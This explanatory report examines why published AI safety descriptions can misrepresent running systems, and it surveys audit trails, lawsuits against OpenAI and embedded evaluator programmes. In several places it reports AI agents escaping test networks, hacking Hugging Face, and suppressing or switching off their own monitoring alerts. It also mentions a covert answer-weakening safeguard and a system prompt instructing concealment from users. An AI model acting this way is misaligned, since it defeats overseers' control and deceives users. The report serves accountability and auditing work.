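A developer can publish an accurate result for the public configuration and still give the wrong impression of its service as a whole if some customers are exempt from the filters. In an example with invented figures, a model completes 30% of harmful requests with the filters off. The filters stop 95% of those completions, so the developer publishes a rate of 1.5%. But 2% of accounts are exempt from the filters, and they are as active as the other accounts and make harmful requests just as often.

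Out of 100,000 harmful requests, 98,000 come from ordinary accounts, and the system completes 1,470 of them. The other 2,000 come from exempt accounts, and the system completes 600. The overall completion rate is therefore about 2.1%. The published 1.5% is accurate for the configuration that the developer tested but misleading about the service, because exempt accounts send 2% of the harmful requests but cause about 29% of the harmful completions, and nobody outside the company can tell.

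Leaving out the exempt accounts distorts the published rate more as the filters improve. If the filters stopped 99% of harmful completions, the published rate would fall to 0.3%, but the overall rate would be about 0.9%, and about two-thirds of the remaining harmful completions would come from the exempt accounts.

The result in the original example depends heavily on the assumption that exempt accounts make harmful requests as often as others. Developers often vet these customers, who are presumably less likely to mean harm. If they made harmful requests at a tenth of the usual rate, they would cause only about 4% of the harmful completions in that example. But one exempt account might belong to a company with thousands of employees, or someone might steal it. An auditor would need to know how many accounts are exempt, which filters they skip and how heavily they use the model.

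Real test results would also be harder to combine than these. A filter that blocks 95% of a developer's test prompts may do worse against skilled attackers. They are better at wording requests to get past the filter, and they also get more out of the model once they are past it.

### Published tests and internal use

A developer's own staff may have exemptions as well. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told journalists on September 29 that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He said that, judging from the recent incidents, the evaluations companies publish before a release may not have matched the settings in which they used the models internally. He called running models with their cybersecurity safeguards off "potentially a factor" in some of the incidents,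 but did not point to a specific case.

OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that some of their usual safeguards were off in the tests behind the July break-ins. But those were tests of hacking ability, so the companies' statements don't show that staff routinely use models without safeguards for ordinary work.

Anthropic's later study supports Chan more directly. Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real, but the models encountered those conditions in practice.

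OpenAI's system card also gives him some support. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced monitoring of all internal work in which Astra models use tools, along with alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. It paused any work that did not meet the new safeguards until the work complied. Some internal work had therefore been running without them, as one would expect with new safeguards, so test results from before the change may not describe the internal system that came after it.

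Chan's claim seems well supported for the period up to July 2026 but less certain for when he made it. By then, Anthropic had reported that its monitoring covered nearly all internal use of agents, and OpenAI had tested Astra on coding tasks from its own staff. However, outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word for the new controls, and running staff tasks in a simulation doesn't test whether the controls on the real internal system are turned on.

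## How public descriptions differ from the running system

Most people outside an AI company learn how its products work from what the company publishes. The company rarely writes these documents to record every setting, so readers can get a wrong idea of the running system even from accurate ones.

### Four kinds of text about one product

A company writes advertisements to sell its product, so it has little reason to mention a control unless the control is a selling point. When Fable 5 came out, Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune magazine that "we are pushing the frontier in a safe manner" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). This was an interview, but an advertisement would contain about as much detail.

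In a launch post, a company tells customers what is new, what it costs and which restrictions they are likely to run into. In a system card, it reports its tests and explains why it thinks the release is safe enough. Anthropic explains in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that a card covers one new model and how that model changes the company's latest risk assessment. Separate Risk Reports cover all its models and safeguards together.

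Anthropic decided for each test whether to examine Mythos 5 or Fable 5, so some results in the card describe a configuration that the public cannot use. The card notes which product each test examined, but charts in three benchmark sections said "Mythos" instead of "Fable" until Anthropic corrected them two days after release.

A configuration record shows which settings were running, for whom and from what date. Engineers need that information to operate the system, but outsiders seldom see it. In early August 2026, the four texts might have described Fable 5's biology filter in these (invented) words:

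| Text | Purpose | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Sell the product | "Frontier intelligence, delivered safely" |
| Launch post | Announce it | "An older model answers some biology questions, and you will see a notice" |
| System card | Justify the release | "The filter lowers the risk that someone uses the model to develop a biological weapon" |
| Configuration record | Show what is running | "Looser filter on since August 6 in our own apps and platform; June filter still on elsewhere" |

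All four could be true at once, but only the last would tell an auditor that two customers had different filters.

The same few gaps recur in public descriptions: a company doesn't mention a control, uses a general phrase with no scope or threshold, makes a statement that is true for only some users, or leaves up a statement that was true only at release. Omissions are probably the hardest to notice, because a reader can ask what a vague phrase means, but nothing prompts them to ask about a control the company never mentioned.

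Even technical documents often use vague phrases. In its revised card, Anthropic writes that its limit on help with AI development "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". A researcher whose work the filter blocks cannot show that this is wrong, because Anthropic neither quantifies "the vast majority" nor lists the work that falls outside it.

The accuracy of a public statement can depend on how a person accesses the model. A launch post that says users will be notified after a block is accurate for the Claude apps but may be wrong for another company's product built on the same model, because that company decides what to tell its users.

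Some statements also go out of date. According to the card, flagged requests in the apps go to "the most recent Claude Opus model", which at release was Opus 4.8. When Anthropic releases a new Opus model, that wording stays true, but the card's comparison between Fable 5's scores and Opus 4.8's no longer describes what a user gets after a block. Goldman mentions another case from earlier in 2026, when developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, and made it worse.

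### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

The launch of Fable 5 on June 9 was an unusually clear example of an omission. Anthropic's launch post named three classes of safeguard, for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). All three had a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

In the system card, Anthropic also described a fourth safeguard, which limited help with developing frontier language models. Such development included building software for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, and designing chips for machine learning. Goldman quotes the original card, where Anthropic described "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" and emphasised that the safeguard was "not visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but users would have no way to know if the answer had been deliberately weakened.

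Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure is a poor guide to how often AI researchers would meet the limit, because most people never ask for help with training a language model. If, hypothetically, 1% of all requests concerned AI development, the limit would affect about 3% of those. Someone who worked on pretraining software all day might trigger it constantly.

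Researchers found the paragraph within hours and objected to it. According to Goldman, critics felt a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them it won't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, objected to losing access to the best models for his research "in an under the table fashion".

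Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everybody else. He said the technology would still advance, but power would become more concentrated. That objection would apply equally if Anthropic had announced the restriction in its launch post.

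Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, and the critics might never have known about it otherwise. But the disclosure was one paragraph in a 319-page document, and customers who read only the launch post would have had good reason to think its list of safeguards was complete. Even a customer who read the whole document could not have known which of their requests the safeguard had affected. To give useful notice, Anthropic would have had to tell people when it was weakening an answer.

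Anthropic said it hid the limit because people can probe visible safeguards, so those have to be made robust, which takes time (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Users who see a block can keep rewording the request until it gets through. This is harder when they see only a mediocre answer, because they don't know whether the filter caught the request or the model couldn't do better. Anthropic also said that it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, and that this allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives.

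The argument for secrecy has some force against attackers, but secrecy also affected people whose requests the filter flagged by mistake. They couldn't report errors they didn't know about, so outsiders had no way to check the claim that such errors were few. A researcher whose experiment went badly couldn't tell whether the idea was poor or Fable 5 had limited its help. Those affected could include people working on AI safety, since they also train and modify models.

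Anthropic reversed the decision almost immediately, telling reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologising. It said flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and warned that users might see more false positives. The 0.03% estimate therefore applies to a safeguard that no longer exists, and the replacement may affect a larger share of traffic. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals altogether.

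On June 11 Anthropic revised the system card and added a change log. According to the log, the company rewrote its description of the safeguard to reflect the fallback to an Opus model and updated references to it throughout the document. It also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier version of the safeguard. The footnote was in a section on the risk that the model might undermine research at other AI developers.

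The change log is better than a silent edit, but it omits the fact that the first version of the safeguard was invisible. Anthropic kept some discussion of the original safeguard in a section on model welfare, which considers whether the model might have interests worth protecting. An auditor reading the safeguards section of the revised card would find only the replacement, and would need a saved copy from June 9 to see the original description. Anthropic may also have revised the card slightly before the product changed, since it said it was making the change that week and that one part of the API would follow a few days later.

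An evaluator who doesn't know that a control exists, or that one has been disabled, will attribute test results to the wrong configuration, usually with errors in opposite directions. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 tasks in building AI training software, but a hidden limit halves its success. An evaluator who doesn't know about the limit will report 30% and conclude that the model is much less capable than it is. An evaluator who believes a disabled filter is on will instead overestimate the protection.

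Recording which model answered would probably not have exposed the limit, because Fable 5 itself produced the weakened answers. METR's tests of how far the model could automate AI research presumably avoided the problem, since METR used Mythos 5. Researchers who ran similar tests on the public product on launch day would not have avoided it. If they had repeated the tests a week later, they might have mistaken the change in the safeguard for a change in the model.

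### A companion that described itself wrongly

Fable 5's card was written by people who knew what the safeguard did, but developers can also describe a system wrongly because they don't know that part of it has never worked. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) report finding this in Lita, an AI companion they had built to start conversations as well as reply to messages. Nine of their colleagues used it on the workplace messaging service Slack for about a month.

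Lita had three layers of long-term memory. The first stored facts about each user, the second stored observations about the user's habits, and the third held a first-person account of how Lita itself was changing. In the second and third layers, the software was supposed to compare each new entry with the stored ones. If two matched, it would merge them and raise its confidence in the result, so that well-supported entries would last and weak ones would eventually drop out.

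Ikeda and Ishikawa compared what Lita claimed about itself, what the users believed and what the logs and program code showed. They classed each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. The layer of facts had worked, and all 253 facts were still there at the end. But the software had never merged any of the 586 entries it made in the other two layers.

The cause was a small programming error. To decide whether two entries matched, the software split each one at the spaces and looked for at least three shared words. The entries were in Japanese, which does not put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as a single word and could never find a match. Confidence stayed at its starting value of 0.3 for every entry.

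The software had nothing to rank the entries by, so it discarded the oldest when a store was full. Only 106 of the 402 observations about users remained. Lita also lost the most observations about the people who talked to it most, keeping 12 of 61 about the most talkative participant and 10 of 15 about the quietest.

The users noticed only some of this. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated Lita's recall of earlier conversations at 67% of the scale, which fits the layer that worked. They rated its understanding of their interests at 50%, although the software had discarded almost three-quarters of the observations behind it. Only one of the nine agreed that Lita felt itself changing through its conversations, a claim that depended on the third layer.

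Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that users can check a system's claims about its behaviour or its relationship with them, but not about its internal workings. A user notices when Lita remembers something, but not when it silently discards an observation. Users could ask for a list of what Lita currently remembered, which would have been accurate but would not have shown the discarded observations.

The study is small, and all the participants worked for the same company as Lita's builders. Most used it in sessions of under five minutes. The questionnaire was anonymous, so nobody can match a person's rating to the records about them. It is also unclear how much the error mattered to users. When Ikeda and Ishikawa reran the stored entries about Lita itself with a working comparison, about a quarter merged under a loose definition of a match but only 0.5% under a strict one. Two people who applied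 the loose definition by hand agreed hardly more often than chance.

None of this affects the finding from the logs, which is more useful to an auditor. The builders were also unaware of the failure when they used Lita's account of itself to write the questionnaire. They discovered only about four months later that the mechanism behind that account had never worked. A list of installed features would have included merging because the code was running, but the logs showed that it had never merged anything.

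The design also included a weekly summary of Lita's memories and a routine for clearing out weak entries. The code for both existed, but no other part of the program called it. Safety controls such as filters and monitors could fail in the same ways as Lita's memory. For example, a filter that split text at spaces to find banned phrases would work in English but miss nearly everything in Japanese, and the company could still truthfully advertise it as running in both languages.

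### When a gap becomes deception

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main national law against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead. Some newer AI laws also ban false statements about safety directly.

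This test deals with some gaps better than others. A company can deceive by not mentioning a control if the omission makes what it did publish misleading. General phrases carry less legal risk, because US courts usually treat vague praise as "puffery" that no reasonable buyer relies on. A claim that a product is "safe" may therefore be harder to challenge than a claim that a filter blocks 99% of attacks, which gives companies a reason to stay vague. If a statement is true for only some users, whether it is deceptive depends largely on whom the company was addressing. A company that leaves an outdated claim on its website is probably still making that claim.

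There is an arguable case that Fable 5's hidden limit was deceptive. A developer could reasonably have read the launch post's list of safeguards as complete, and the anger among researchers suggests that the limit mattered to their choice of tool. Anthropic could answer that it published the limit the same day and that the limit affected very few requests. However, the FTC has long held that fine print may not cure a misleading impression, and one paragraph in 319 pages is close to fine print. The safeguard's short duration would presumably do more to reduce any penalty than to show that nobody was likely to be misled at the time.

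The FTC is investigating the whole AI industry. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) says the investigation followed the attack on Hugging Face, though Axios reported in September that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. She adds that such investigations can take years.

State governments have moved faster. On June 1, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, among other grounds. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI released a product that encourages self-harm and violence while "falsely assuring users it was safe". The case concerns the public version of ChatGPT, whereas California's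 later suit is mainly about systems that no customer ever used.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks that AI models carried out on their own. Bonta's claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law is partly about what OpenAI told people. He also claims that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. A court could accept the nuisance claim even if it found all of OpenAI's public statements accurate.

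The California Attorney General's Office challenges specific safety claims by OpenAI in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products, including robust monitoring of its models and test environments secure enough to keep the models from breaking out. According to the complaint, OpenAI also said that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

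California calls these statements misleading. It says OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while training and experimenting with the models. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

Some of what OpenAI has published supports California's account. Its models had found a route to the internet by May 26, and its staff let the cybersecurity test continue after an alert in June. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers thought important.

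OpenAI had a network restriction, and its security tools raised alerts, so a statement that it used isolated environments and monitoring would have been partly true. The opening paragraphs of the complaint paraphrase the company's assurances without quoting them, and whether those assurances were misleading will depend largely on their exact words and dates. It would be hard to prove that "we monitor our models" was misleading, but much easier to prove it of "we constantly monitor all our experiments."

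California courts ask whether a statement is likely to deceive members of the public, and the state need not show that any particular person relied on it. OpenAI could still argue that people choose ChatGPT for what it does and that few care how the company sets up its research computers. The state's best reply may be that OpenAI presented its care in testing as a reason to trust the company as a whole. The nuisance claim fits the harm to the organisations whose computers the agents broke into better, because they may never have read those statements.

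According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure it had not published. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Without knowing what OpenAI counts as losing control, an outsider can't say how many were serious. Still, the figure suggests that anyone relying on OpenAI's published incidents would have underestimated how often its controls failed.

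According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, Bonta also cites an early October report from OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If an agent can turn off the monitor, a company's accurate statement that it monitors its agents can become false without any employee changing a setting or knowing about it.

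OpenAI rejects the accusations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California seemed to be picking on one company for a problem that all the leading AI developers had found. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He added that the company had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

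Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar trouble, and Anthropic's own break-ins are an example. That is relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't answer the claim about its public statements, because a company can share a problem with its competitors and still mislead people about how well it controls it. The reports OpenAI published after July also came too late to correct what customers believed in June. However, Pusateri was speaking to the press, and OpenAI may respond to the deception claim more directly in court. No judge has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

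California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court counted each person who saw a misleading statement as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests its models, which would probably affect the company more.

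The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the investigators. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which contained only general descriptions of some of the incidents. Pusateri told Myrow that OpenAI had not stonewalled and had briefed the office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can give briefings without handing over any logs. If the state's account is right, even an attorney general with subpoena power has so far received mostly the kind of descriptions OpenAI writes for the public.

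Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit might lead to "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened" through discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. Myrow notes that the public may see little of this evidence if the case settles before trial.

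## What auditors and regulators need to see

An investigator who wants more than a company's own description has to know which records to ask for. Five questions cover most of what matters about a configuration: what was running, for whom, when, on whose authority, and with which controls off. Each question can be answered from certain records, but there are also records that only appear to answer it.

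| Question | Evidence that answers it | Evidence that only seems to |
|---|---|---|
| What was running? | Logs of the exact model snapshot, prompt and filter versions behind each answer | The product name or the system card |
| For whom? | Account settings, checked against logs of the filters that each account's requests passed through | The published terms of an access programme |
| When? | Time-stamped records of changes, for every place where the product runs | The date of an announcement |
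| On whose authority? | An approval from a named person, with the reason and any limits | A policy on who may approve changes |
| With which controls off? | A list of deliberate exceptions, plus recent tests of the controls that should be on | A settings page that lists every control as "on" |

The weaker evidence is easy to accept because it is often accurate. For example, August 6 is the correct date for Fable 5's looser biology filter on Anthropic's platform, but it could be wrong for a bank that uses the model through Amazon's cloud.

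An auditor can learn from a policy who may approve a test with the filters off, but not whether that person actually approved it. For OpenAI's June alert, an auditor would want to know whether anyone with the authority to stop the test considered the on-call staff's advice to let it run, and whether they knew which safeguards were off.

The question about disabled controls is the hardest to answer, because a company can list only the exceptions it knows about. So the auditor also needs test results for the controls that are supposed to be on, such as evidence that an attempt to reach the internet from inside an isolated network failed.

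### Reconstructing a past configuration

Auditors often arrive months after an event, when the company has already changed the system, so they need records that let them reconstruct the configuration as it was. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a chronological, tamper-evident record that connects technical changes with the decisions behind them. An organisation could use this record to work out afterwards "what changed, when, and who authorized it".

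They illustrate the need with an invented bank. It buys a model from a developer and trains it further on old customer-service conversations to answer questions about mortgages. Engineers write the prompts, set up filters and connect the assistant to a catalogue of current rates. They release it to some customers with a feature flag, a software switch that turns a feature on for chosen users. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then judged unsuitable.

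To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model served that customer, which prompts and settings were active, and how its engineers had set the feature flag. Asking today's assistant the same question would prove little, because any of these could have changed. The bank also needs the catalogue as it was at the time, because the assistant may have given sensible advice based on rates that have since been withdrawn. Finally, it needs to know who approved the release, and whether anyone made an emergency fix and with what authority. Ojewale and colleagues observe that many organisations scatter such information across engineering tools, configuration files and email threads.

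The second invented case is a clinic where an assistant drafts notes after each visit and suggests follow-up care. The clinic relies on doctors to check the drafts, but notices delays in following up abnormal test results. Investigators would need the assistant's version history and a count of how often doctors accepted its suggestions with hardly any edits. The doctors' review is a safety control, and doctors can stop checking carefully without anyone changing a setting, so a record limited to software changes would miss the problem.

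System cards usually describe a system at its release, so auditors can't rely on them to track later changes. Version-control tools track changes but often leave out who approved them and why. Ojewale and colleagues would give approvals and waivers their own entries in the audit trail. They also want companies to use shared identifiers, so that a bank could match its records to those of the model's developer. Otherwise, a change by the developer, such as a revised fallback routing, might not appear in the bank's trail.

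An audit trail is at least partly compatible with strict privacy rules. A developer that keeps no conversations for a customer can still record which model and filters ran on that customer's account each day. An investigator could then reconstruct the configuration, but not what anyone asked or what the model answered.

Tamper-evidence shows whether someone altered an entry later, but even a complete audit trail cannot establish that the entry was accurate when it was written. A record that Anthropic's test network was closed, for example, would have been wrong from the start.

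### Four jobs that need different evidence

A product auditor checks one system as a particular group of people uses it, perhaps for a hospital considering buying it. The auditor needs the hospital's own configuration and evidence that the published tests used a similar one. Much of the existing outside testing has a different purpose. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested abilities such as planning laboratory work and evading oversight. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that some outside cybersecurity tests use custom configurations with lowered safeguards, which differ from its public products and from what the hospital would buy.

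A company-wide auditor looks at everything the developer runs, including systems with no product name. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this with the example of the Hugging Face attack, which arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to catch. It also points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. An auditor needs a full inventory of deployments to check that. Without one, they could have checked the monitor on OpenAI's coding work before July and missed the hacking test, which the monitor didn't cover.

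METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early example of a company-wide assessment. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report that disclosed only the private information the companies had approved. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not anyone is releasing a model.

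An incident investigator has a narrower subject but needs more detail about it, including raw logs, alerts and the messages staff exchanged during the incident. Lack of time can limit an investigation as much as lack of access. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually got six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

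Mother Jones concludes that this was not exactly a complete study, which seems fair. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, wrote afterwards that the agents' analysis was often wrong or missing key details. The researchers' difficulty also suggests that investigators can receive a great deal of evidence from a company and still be unable to use it well. With a reliable timeline of which controls were on and when, they could presumably have spent more of the six days on the important parts.

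A regulator has to decide whether a company obeyed the law or told the public the truth. In many cases it needs less technical depth than an incident investigator, but stronger proof of where a record came from and whether anyone could have altered it. It also needs records it can compare across companies. Ojewale and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example, which requires automatic logging in high-risk systems so that regulators can check whether they operated as intended. In a case about public statements, like California's, the state has to show what was running when OpenAI gave each assurance, so a record of how OpenAI configured its tests after the attack wouldn't help.

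### Why querying the system from outside is not enough

Anyone with an account can send a model questions and study the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this "black-box" access gives auditors too little information. Auditors cannot study the parts of a system separately, so they may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. They can also draw misleading conclusions from the inputs they happened to try, and when they find a failure, they learn little about its cause.

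Casper and colleagues recommend two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine the model's weights and internal activity, or train it further to bring out hidden abilities. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests. The second kind probably matters more for questions about configuration, because an auditor could have all of a model's weights and still not know where the company had set a filter's threshold or which customers were exempt from the filter.

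Some controls don't change the system's answers. For example, a tester can't tell whether a monitor is storing conversations for later review, except perhaps by misusing an account until the company closes it. Exemptions are also hard to find from outside, because a tester with ordinary accounts could send a million requests without encountering the exempt version.

Rare failures are also hard to observe. In July, Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500 runs. At that rate, an auditor would need around 70,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An engineer with access to the test environment could have discovered the open network by trying one connection.

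Auditors and regulators also need to see system prompts, because the harmful part may be an instruction to hide something. Lin and colleagues designed a way to audit the prompt text directly. They scored each relevant passage +1 if it protected users and −1 if it worked against them. They grouped the passages under eight headings, such as honesty about being an AI, privacy, safe use of tools, and respect for the user's control, and tied each heading to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Experts carried out the audits with help from language models.

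Only 21 of the 88 products had protective instructions under all eight headings. The average number of protective instructions more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, but companies differed widely. Anthropic's products averaged 62.3 protective instructions and almost no problematic ones, while some organisations averaged fewer than five protective ones. Protective and problematic instructions often appeared in the same prompt.

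Several of the problematic instructions would be very hard to detect by asking the assistant questions. One prompt told the assistant to subtly work a user's personal information into its answers and never reveal that it had access to that information. Another told it to ignore certain nonsensical commands without telling the user. Someone testing these products would see a well-judged answer or an apparent glitch, with no particular reason to suspect an instruction.

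The scores are a rough guide. A trivial courtesy and a rule about suicide each count as +1, and a long prompt has more room for protective sentences than a short one. A model that learned a behaviour in training may not need an instruction for it. The prompt also shows only what the operator asked for, and the model may not comply. But an auditor who has the exact wording can test for compliance, whereas an outsider has to guess what to test.

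Lin and colleagues accept that companies have some good reasons to keep prompts private, since attackers could exploit published prompts. They propose that developers submit prompts confidentially to independent auditors before release, and that products that pass receive a public certificate. But an operator can rewrite a prompt in seconds, so the certificate might cover a prompt the product no longer uses.

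One advantage of outside testing over reading records is that it checks the running system rather than the company's description of it. A few questions in Japanese would expose a filter that works only in English, even if the company's records list it as on for both languages. Inside access may be most useful for showing auditors what to test from outside.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

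Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know what the auditor verified and what the auditor assumed.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with some private information | Much of what the company says about it | The best of current practice |
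| AAL-2 | More private information, and the company's risks as a whole | Less of what the company says | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Few assumptions, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any deception that would materially affect the findings | No need to assume the company is honest | Not yet feasible |

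Suppose a company claims that it monitors all its internal agents. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitor on one system and accept the company's word that the monitor covers the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview staff and compare the monitor's logs with the company's list of deployments. At AAL-3, the auditor might search the company's computing records for deployments missing from the list. At AAL-4, the auditor would need to rule out hidden deployments, perhaps by accounting for all the company's computing hardware. Nobody can yet do that reliably at a large AI company.

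The levels apply to more than access to models. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. For example, an accurate test of Fable 5's filters is not evidence that Anthropic's internal systems have filters. Brundage's co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit research lab Transluce, all of which could gain work from a demand for audits. Their recommendations therefore need careful examination, but the distinction between verified and assumed claims is still useful.

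They also argue that auditors should state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding should lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. Fable 5, for example, kept its name while its filters changed. If an auditor had approved the filters at launch on June 9, the cybersecurity finding would have lapsed on July 1, when the model returned with a new classifier. The biology finding would have lapsed on Anthropic's own platform on August 6, but remained valid on other clouds until the looser filter reached them.

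It seems sensible to tie each audit finding to the particular controls it depends on, so that a new biology filter cancels only the findings about biology. Cancelling the whole audit after any change would be unworkable, because developers adjust prompts and software constantly, but ignoring small changes would let them add up. Someone also has to notice the changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest automated monitoring for settings that change quickly, a fresh review after a major release or incident, and periodic in-depth assessments of things that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions.

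### The assessors inside OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. An auditor with an ordinary researcher's access could look up settings, read alerts and ask colleagues which controls were off. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had already found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a summer pilot.

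On November 16, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems.

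Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

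Apollo's terms for publication are unusually detailed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's plan to publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

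The rule on attestation could help or hinder an audit of disabled controls. A formal statement from OpenAI that a monitor was off would be much stronger evidence than an employee's recollection, and OpenAI would find it hard to retract. But if an employee told Apollo that a monitor was off and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo would need access to the right logs before it could publish this. Otherwise, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something.

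METR will first examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Within agreed limits, METR can set its own priorities, query versions of the model from different stages of training and read the monitoring records for the run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring, which is the closest of the planned studies to an audit of a safety control. Mother Jones found a footnote in OpenAI's announcement where the company conceded that the alignment assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that evaluators would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee has.

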